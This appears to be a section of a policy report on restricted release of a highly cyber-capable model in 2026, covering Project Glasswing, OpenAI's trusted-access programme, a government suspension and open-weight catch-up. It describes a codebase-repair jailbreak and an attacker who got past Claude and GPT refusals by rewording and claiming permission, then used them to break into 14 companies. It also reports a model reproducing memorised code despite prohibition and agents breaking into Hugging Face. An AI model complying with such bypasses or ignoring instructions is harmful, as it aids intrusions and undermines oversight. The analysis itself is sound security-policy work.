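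*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. By the end of the month it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News. Anthropic was evidently still willing to pause, but a rival deciding in February whether to hold back its own model could not have counted on that.

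## April to June 2026: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Six weeks earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to hold back dangerous models whatever its rivals did, but it said it did not plan to make this one generally available. Instead, it gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing.

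### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three cases that developers had already fixed. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, had gone unnoticed for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

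Earlier Claude models could also find serious flaws, but they could rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's layers of defence, so the results overstate what either model could do to an ordinary user's browser.

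Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to develop an attack overnight and found a working one in the morning.

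The direct risk therefore lay mostly in exploiting flaws, because anyone who only wanted to find them could already use Opus 4.6 instead. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, provided independent evidence of what the model could do. The institute had built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could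 plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model got stuck on a second simulation, of an industrial plant's systems. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

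Anthropic's eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it generated.

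Anthropic said that before releasing the model more widely, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them on a less capable Opus model. It set no date or measurable standard in the announcement, so it would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

### Restricting the model and announcing it

Anthropic set an example of caution for rivals by restricting Mythos Preview, but it also described what the model could do, which showed them that such abilities were feasible.

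Anthropic had held back its first Claude in 2022 without telling the public, but this time other developers could see what the company was giving up and why. Anthropic clearly hoped they would follow its example. It invited other AI companies to help set industry standards and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. But the evidence that anyone did follow that spring is mainly one product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI announced a week later and which grew out of earlier work.

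Rivals learned something useful from the announcement. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model's skill at attacking software had come with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than from specific training. Other leading developers were pursuing the same improvements. Carlini and colleagues also reported that the thousand runs that turned up the old OpenBSD flaw, along with several dozen other findings, had cost less than $20,000 in total.

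It is harder to show that this changed what the leading companies did. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published on 5 February 2026, had already predicted that many models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available, some with open weights. By early June people were using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, said it was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI had probably started work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, because two months is very little time to plan, train and test a new model. Smaller developers may have put more money into cyber abilities after April, but that would show up mainly in budgets they keep private.

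Anthropic could not easily have restricted the model without saying so, because it was reporting serious flaws to software maintainers worldwide, who would have wondered where the reports came from. Carlini and colleagues also used the announcement to urge defenders outside the programme to look for flaws with models already on sale and to install patches faster, because Mythos Preview could turn a published fix into an attack on anyone who had not installed it.

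### OpenAI's offer a week later

On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for security work and made less likely to refuse security requests. OpenAI offered the model to verified defenders through an access programme. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the model appeared to be OpenAI's response to Mythos.

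OpenAI had launched that programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. It launched the programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The February pilot already included identity checks, an invitation-only route to more permissive models and $10 million in credits for defenders. OpenAI therefore did not get the idea of restricted cyber access from Project Glasswing. It may have brought its April announcement forward or enlarged the programme because of Mythos, but a week is a short time to train and test even a variant of an existing model, and OpenAI said it was preparing for more capable models of its own.

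| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| What members get | A model that Anthropic withholds from the public | Public models with fewer refusals; GPT-5.4-Cyber in the highest tiers |
| Coverage | About 50 organisations in April; about 150 more from June | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned |
| Vetting | Anthropic selects organisations | Identity check for individuals; further proof of defensive work for higher tiers |
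| Speed | Some partners started weeks before the announcement; next large intake eight weeks after it | Automated checks at the entry level; GPT-5.4-Cyber opened gradually |
| Credits | Up to $100 million | $10 million |

OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Glasswing, though it did not name Anthropic. It promised clear criteria that small organisations could meet as well as large ones. Under the entry-level rule, a freelance security researcher could apply by submitting a photograph of a government identity document, which the company Persona processed. In April, Anthropic had no such route into Glasswing for most individuals, although it invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme.

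The rules differed less for the most permissive tools. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* put the first group at a few hundred users. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined its programme. Five of them, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI still wrote the criteria and chose who got the strongest tools.

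An identity check establishes who a person is but gives little evidence of what they intend. OpenAI acknowledged that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, so it kept monitoring users after admitting them and limited access in settings where it could not see what they were doing. Anthropic's selection was slower and narrower, but it kept the model away from almost everyone whose intentions might be in doubt.

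OpenAI's model was probably also less dangerous than Mythos Preview. When the AI Security Institute tested the ordinary GPT-5.4 on the 32-step simulation, it completed no more steps on average than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16. OpenAI could therefore have weighed risk exactly as Anthropic did and still admitted more people. GPT-5.4-Cyber was more permissive than the version tested, so the gap between the two companies' models may have been smaller than it was in this test.

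### Whether the danger was real

Some critics suspected a publicity campaign, as others had with GPT-2 in 2019. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that the model's 244-page system card did not count the flaws the model had found. The word "thousands" appeared in the card once, about something else. Anthropic claimed thousands of flaws only in the launch announcement and the accompanying technical post.

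Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were hard to verify. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, so publishing the rest would have helped attackers. As a partial substitute, Anthropic published *cryptographic hashes* of some of the unpublished reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can work out the document's contents from it. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had that document in April. Until then the hash proves very little, since the document could be empty.

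Anthropic's other evidence came from security contractors it had hired, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Anthropic extrapolated from this to an estimate of more than a thousand critical flaws. But it sent the most serious reports to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. By June the partners had done some checking of their own and had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

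Epoch AI reported another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and OpenAI had launched it without causing a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though it covers only a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, because OpenAI was using refusals and monitoring on its public models and defenders had by then been patching for weeks.

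The British results make it hard to dismiss the announcement as mere publicity. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from June, notes that some observers regarded Anthropic's emphasis on safety as marketing. The company did benefit from the attention, but that doesn't make its warning false. By April there was good evidence that the model had this capability, though how much damage it would have caused is still a guess.

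### Who decides which defenders go first

Anthropic, a private company, had in effect decided which organisations would get the best tool to protect themselves. All eleven launch partners were based in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also gained a commercial advantage over competitors that Anthropic had not picked.

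Anthropic replied that its partners maintain software everybody depends on. If Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, customers who never had access to Mythos Preview benefit too. This is a good reason to start with the makers of operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for choosing a particular bank, whose access mainly protects its own systems. Anthropic also proposed that an independent body might run such projects in the long term, so it did not claim that it should choose defenders forever.

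Open-source software is a more awkward case because volunteers maintain much of the code in which the model was finding flaws, and most of them had no access to the model in April. Anthropic included the Linux Foundation among its partners, gave $2.5 million through it to two security projects, and gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It also paid people to check its reports before sending them, so that false alarms would not overwhelm maintainers.

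But these maintainers now had more trouble fixing flaws than finding them. Anthropic gave them 90 days to fix a reported flaw, plus up to 45 more, before it would publish the details. Suppose a volunteer can check and fix two serious flaws a week and receives 40 reports at once. The last fix will be ready after 20 weeks, or 140 days, five days past the extended deadline. Access to the model would help the volunteer draft patches, but someone would still have to review them. Money for more reviewers might help at least as much as access.

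### Whether other companies would have done the same

According to the LessWrong post quoted in the first section, OpenAI and Google would probably have behaved responsibly with a model like Mythos. OpenAI's February pilot supports that view. Before either announcement, the company had also begun training its models specifically to handle cyber requests safely, starting with GPT-5.2.

Yet OpenAI seems to have had a different idea of responsible behaviour. On 14 April it said that its existing kind of safeguards was good enough for broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of them to be enough for more powerful ones. It planned to restrict only models trained to be more permissive about cyber work. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for all uses, including writing, science and ordinary programming, because it did not think its safeguards were ready. OpenAI would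 probably have sold a version of such a model with safeguards to the public straight away and offered a more permissive one to verified defenders. Its handling of GPT-5.5 fits this, although by then the public already knew about the ability from Anthropic.

OpenAI thus copied little of what was new in Anthropic's decision. OpenAI may even have influenced Anthropic, which by June was also offering a guarded model to the public and a less guarded one to chosen users. On 6 October Anthropic announced an expanded Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers for which security teams could apply, and moved the Glasswing members into it. The expanded program is much more like OpenAI's system than April's invitation list was. But Anthropic may have developed it independently, since it had mentioned a verification programme in a footnote to its April announcement, and any company that wants to serve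 thousands of defenders needs a way for them to apply.

### The general release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

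Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5's main safeguard was to pass risky requests in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to extract its abilities to train another model, to Claude Opus 4.8. That model was not capable enough to carry out the dangerous requests. Anthropic said requests were passed on in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Some customers disliked the rule, and many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much.

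Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the protections. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This result made the vague condition Anthropic had set in April somewhat more concrete. But Fable 5 still had the underlying cyber ability, so the public's safety depended on the safeguards. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) obscures this, though the article says that Anthropic had blocked the cyber tasks.

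The public release also came before many of the disclosure deadlines. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April had until at least 6 July to fix the flaw. If the safeguards on Fable 5 had failed badly in its first weeks, attackers could have looked for flaws that defenders knew about but had not yet fixed.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government intervened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, on national security grounds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department was using export controls. The order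 covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

The order did not cover American users. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic disagreed with the suspension but was legally required to carry it out, so this was not another case of a developer choosing to hold back.

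The government gave no specific reason in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the discovery to researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that if the government withdrew models for weaknesses this narrow, no leading developer could launch one.

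If Anthropic's description is accurate, this marginal-risk argument is strong for that demonstration. Officials may have worried about what else the same method could unlock, and a few minor examples would not settle that concern. The government did not set out its evidence in the letter, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two positions. This kind of jailbreak also has no simple fix, because defenders want such a model to find and repair flaws in code.

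*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic regained partial access to Mythos 5 customers on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

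After this, other developers might reasonably decide to say less about their next models. Anthropic had said more than anyone about how dangerous its model was, and it lost its best products for almost three weeks even though, according to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 could do what the officials objected to. The episode only gives developers an incentive to say less, and one that did so for this reason would be unlikely to announce it.

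### What the delay cost Anthropic

In October 2026 Amodei claimed that Anthropic had lost much of a several-month lead by holding the model back from February to June. If so, the size of that sacrifice should make the company's caution more convincing to others, though it might also make them less willing to imitate it.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June, which accounts for about two of the four months. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they had been testing the model for about a month, and some partners had been using it for several weeks. The model therefore existed by early March. Only Anthropic's staff can know whether it had a version fit for sale in February. The safeguards it later considered necessary were not ready then, so it needed part of the wait to finish the product it eventually sold.

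The size of the lost lead depends on what Amodei meant by a lead. If he meant time alone on the market, the loss can be calculated once we know when a rival caught up. For example, if a rival would have released an equally good model six months after February, waiting four months would have cut Anthropic's time alone from six months to two. GPT-5.5 roughly marks when a rival caught up in cyber ability, but a model can match another at finding security flaws and still be worse at ordinary office work.

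A technical lead is different, because Anthropic could keep using the model and developing its successor while it kept the public out. Holding the model back may have protected that kind of lead, since rivals could not collect its answers to train their own models. Anthropic did give up sales, experience with customers and perhaps recruits. But at $125 per million output tokens, Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5 would, so fewer customers might have paid for it. To quantify the loss, an outsider would need Anthropic's sales forecasts from February and its estimate at the time of how far behind its rivals were.

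## June to October 2026: open-weight models catch up, and what withholding was worth

How much misuse Anthropic prevented by withholding Mythos Preview depended on how soon attackers could get a substitute and whether it was hosted or had open weights.

### When the substitutes arrived

The first substitute was a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which roughly matched the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced in April. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6, a difference within the margin of error according to The Decoder. In May, AISI reported 3 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10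 for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed the industrial simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete.

Open-weight models took longer. The Chinese company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model tested so far. It was still not a substitute for Mythos Preview. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on 70 short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, then nearly seven months old, on the network simulations. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed by five months on the short tasks and by more on the 32-step simulation. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind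 the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 more highly. They found it on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Both assessments can be right, because Mythos Preview stood out mainly for exploiting flaws, and GLM-5.2 could be a good substitute for finding flaws but a poor one for exploiting them.

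Adding AISI's lag to 7 April puts the arrival of an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been unusually large jumps. Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to twelve months, according to Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised the weights in about two weeks.

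Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks, it reported that GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures.

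Anthropic's researchers compared it with the older Mythos Preview. On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models with Mythos-like abilities "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 had built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. So GLM-5.3 had caught up with the model of April but not with that of June. (Z.ai's ExploitBench percentages are higher because they give credit for getting part of the way to an attack.)

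Anthropic sells a competing product, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that the company was preparing to go public. But CAISI had already published its own assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Access | Comparable Claude model | Time since 7 April |
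|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | Hosted | Mythos Preview | Under 4 weeks |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Open weights | Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 10 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | Open weights | Below Mythos Preview | 16 weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Hosted | Mythos Preview, at exploits | 18 weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Open weights | The same | 20 weeks |

(The GPT-5.5 row uses AISI's dating of that model's jump in ability. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI found it better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, but on Anthropic's harder internal test it never succeeded, while GLM-5.3 did in 4 percent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6.)

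Anthropic can take credit for only part of the 20 weeks. An attacker who could get past a hosted model's refusals could have used GPT-5.5 long before August. Anthropic was also never likely to publish the weights of Mythos Preview. Its realistic alternative in April was to sell hosted access to everyone, with safeguards it considered unready. The restriction therefore prevented whatever harm those safeguards would have let through until June, minus what attackers could do with GPT-5.5. The rest of the 20 weeks depended on other leading developers also keeping their weights private, and on how fast Z.ai could train.

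According to Axios, Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, access to hosted American models shortened the lag.

### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can steal a withheld model, train another model on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software often can't. Withholding may therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

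Suppose a developer withholds a model, and sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λS a year and defenders at a constant rate of λD. Someone who has waited ten months is then no more likely to find a substitute in the next month than someone who has waited one. In a group with rate λ, the share that has a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

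Commey uses λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70 as illustrations, not estimates. They imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After six months:

- adversaries with a substitute: 1 − e^(−0.95 × 0.5) = 38%
- defenders with a substitute: 1 − e^(−0.70 × 0.5) = 30%

To compare the two groups over all future time, Commey discounts later access at a rate ρ. Someone who gets a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaged over the possible values of T, this is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). With Commey's ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. This value increases with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more discounted access time than defenders exactly when λS exceeds λD.

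This does not mean the developer should release the model. After six months, a release would have given the capability to the 62 percent of adversaries who would otherwise still lack it, and to 70 percent of defenders. For these two groups alone, that looks like a small net gain for defence. But Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get and rarely find substitutes on their own. A release would give nearly all of them the capability. Whether to release therefore depends on how much damage they would do and how much protection the extra defenders would provide.

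Commey compares four policies on this basis: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. With the illustrative values, a long defender-first window does best, slightly ahead of publishing the weights at once with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These figures depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not odds. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of combinations with the narrowest range and 32 percent with the widest.

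### How much of a head start defenders get

A defender-first window works only if the defenders inside it put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the adversary in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

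Suppose the window is four months, roughly the time from the Mythos announcement to GLM-5.3, and μ is 2, so that a defender needs six months on average to find a flaw, fix it and install the patch. Then the first factor is 2/2.95, or 0.68, the second is 1 − e^(−0.98), or 0.63, and the chance of a real head start is 42 percent. With Commey's baseline of 2.5 for μ, the chance would be 50 percent.

| Defender's average time to deploy | Length of window | Chance of a head start |
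|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 months | 13% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 64% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 65% |

Halving the time defenders need helps about as much as making the window three times longer. Paying people to review and install patches may therefore help more than withholding the model for more months, and it doesn't deny anyone access.

Some of Commey's assumptions fit the events of 2026 badly. Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to both on the same day. Commey also assumes that each group either has the capability or lacks it, which leaves out partial substitutes such as GLM-5.2. The largest omission for the question of precedent is how other laboratories respond, because Commey studies one laboratory and treats the conduct of all others as given. Both λS and λD would fall if Anthropic's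 restriction persuaded other developers to wait, and rise if its announcement spurred them on. Commey's calculation covers the direct harm (D) in the first section's formula but not the precedent term.

### Patches and attacks

A flaw stays open to attack until it is fixed, and in April maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the time from getting access to having a tested patch in use. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check AI-assisted reports of flaws and pass them to the right defenders. It had begun taking reports, but Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for repairs.

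Z.ai reported a similar backlog. It worked with Chinese security teams and found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. When it launched GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them, or 2 percent, and was still notifying the affected projects about the rest.

The security blogger Joshua Saxe is more optimistic. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he writes that defenders using the best models fixed newly found flaws far faster than attackers exploited them, though he gives no numbers.

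The best-documented attack from these months did not require a model like Mythos. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an OALABS Research report on a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Investigators found his name in a résumé he had edited on a hacked server. His requests were often vague, but Claude worked out which services were exposed, wrote the attack code and collected the data. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission.

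Anyone could buy those two models, so withholding Mythos Preview did nothing to stop him. This is only one case, but it suggests that people with little skill, who gain most from an easy release, can use a moderately capable model to carry out real break-ins. On 1 July, Saxe (2026) wrote in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mostly described AI improving familiar methods such as phishing and reconnaissance. He saw no sign of the crisis that supporters of restriction had led people to expect.

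That was reasonable evidence in July, when nobody had published a model as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. The same silence would be weaker evidence after August, because an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no record with a provider, and investigators may never learn which model he used.

Open weights also helped one set of defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's response team wanted to use AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial hosted models refused while the incident was still under way, because the records contained real attack commands. The team used its own copy of GLM-5.2 instead, which also kept the evidence in house. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much GLM-5.2 itself contributed.

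### From test scores to damage

Because AISI's simulated networks are undefended, a score on them is a poor guide to how many real companies an attacker could break into.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability to discover flaws if it memorised the code in training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source software and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, memorised code contributed to the answer. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Such memory would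 be of little use against a company's private software.

Even a real crash may not reveal a useful flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the paper introducing CyberGym reported 759 crashes, of which people confirmed 9 as previously unknown flaws, about 1 in 84. An attacker with a confirmed flaw and a working exploit must then find a target running the vulnerable version, get in, avoid notice and profit from the break-in. If one of those later steps limits attackers, a model that writes twice as many exploits will not double the number of successful attacks.

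Test scores can also understate the danger because they leave out price. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it chained them into an attack in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. GLM-5.3 succeeded on the Chrome test about one time in eight, so an attacker who can afford eight attempts does not need a better model.

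### The case for wide availability

Saxe would have put the best hosted models on general sale, with monitoring and quick action against abuse. He thinks attackers were already wary of these models because the provider keeps logs, which would expose the methods and targets of anyone it caught. In his account, GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because attackers could run it privately on eight high-end chips and train it to comply with every request. He thinks keeping Mythos from the public after that mainly deprived defenders of it.

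He also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and can check their code before they ship it. He argues that a skilled team can already break into any organisation by traditional means, so a better model adds less to what the team can do.

Uren comes to a similar conclusion from the Addis Ababa case. A model cannot distinguish a criminal from a hired tester by the wording of a request, so stricter refusals won't achieve much. He expects everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without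 Mythos.

Uren's 26 June headline calling the debate moot was premature. The best open-weight model was then at the level of Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and another two months passed before anyone could download a model equal to Mythos Preview. AISI treats such a lag as time for defenders to prepare. Delaying a capability that is certain to spread can still be worthwhile, provided that people fix flaws in the meantime. That condition is the weak point in the case for delay, because the public data mostly covers flaws found rather than flaws fixed.

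Saxe's argument about logs is persuasive, but it is an argument against open weights. If fear of exposure was holding attackers back, then Z.ai did harm by removing that fear, and an American company that published a stronger model would do more harm. Saxe still wants American companies to publish such models. He fears that businesses in democracies will otherwise give Chinese models the power to execute commands on their servers, and he thinks this danger far outweighs the extra help to attackers. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate either. His comparison with skilled teams also leaves out attackers like the man in Addis Ababa, who had much more to gain from a capable model.

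By July, Saxe and Anthropic held similar views on hosted models. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public with monitoring, and Saxe, like Anthropic, had criticised the shutdown in June. They still disagreed about the two months before Fable 5 went on sale and about how much a hosted model should refuse. The Hugging Face incident supports Saxe's view on refusals.

### Whether the example reached open-weight developers

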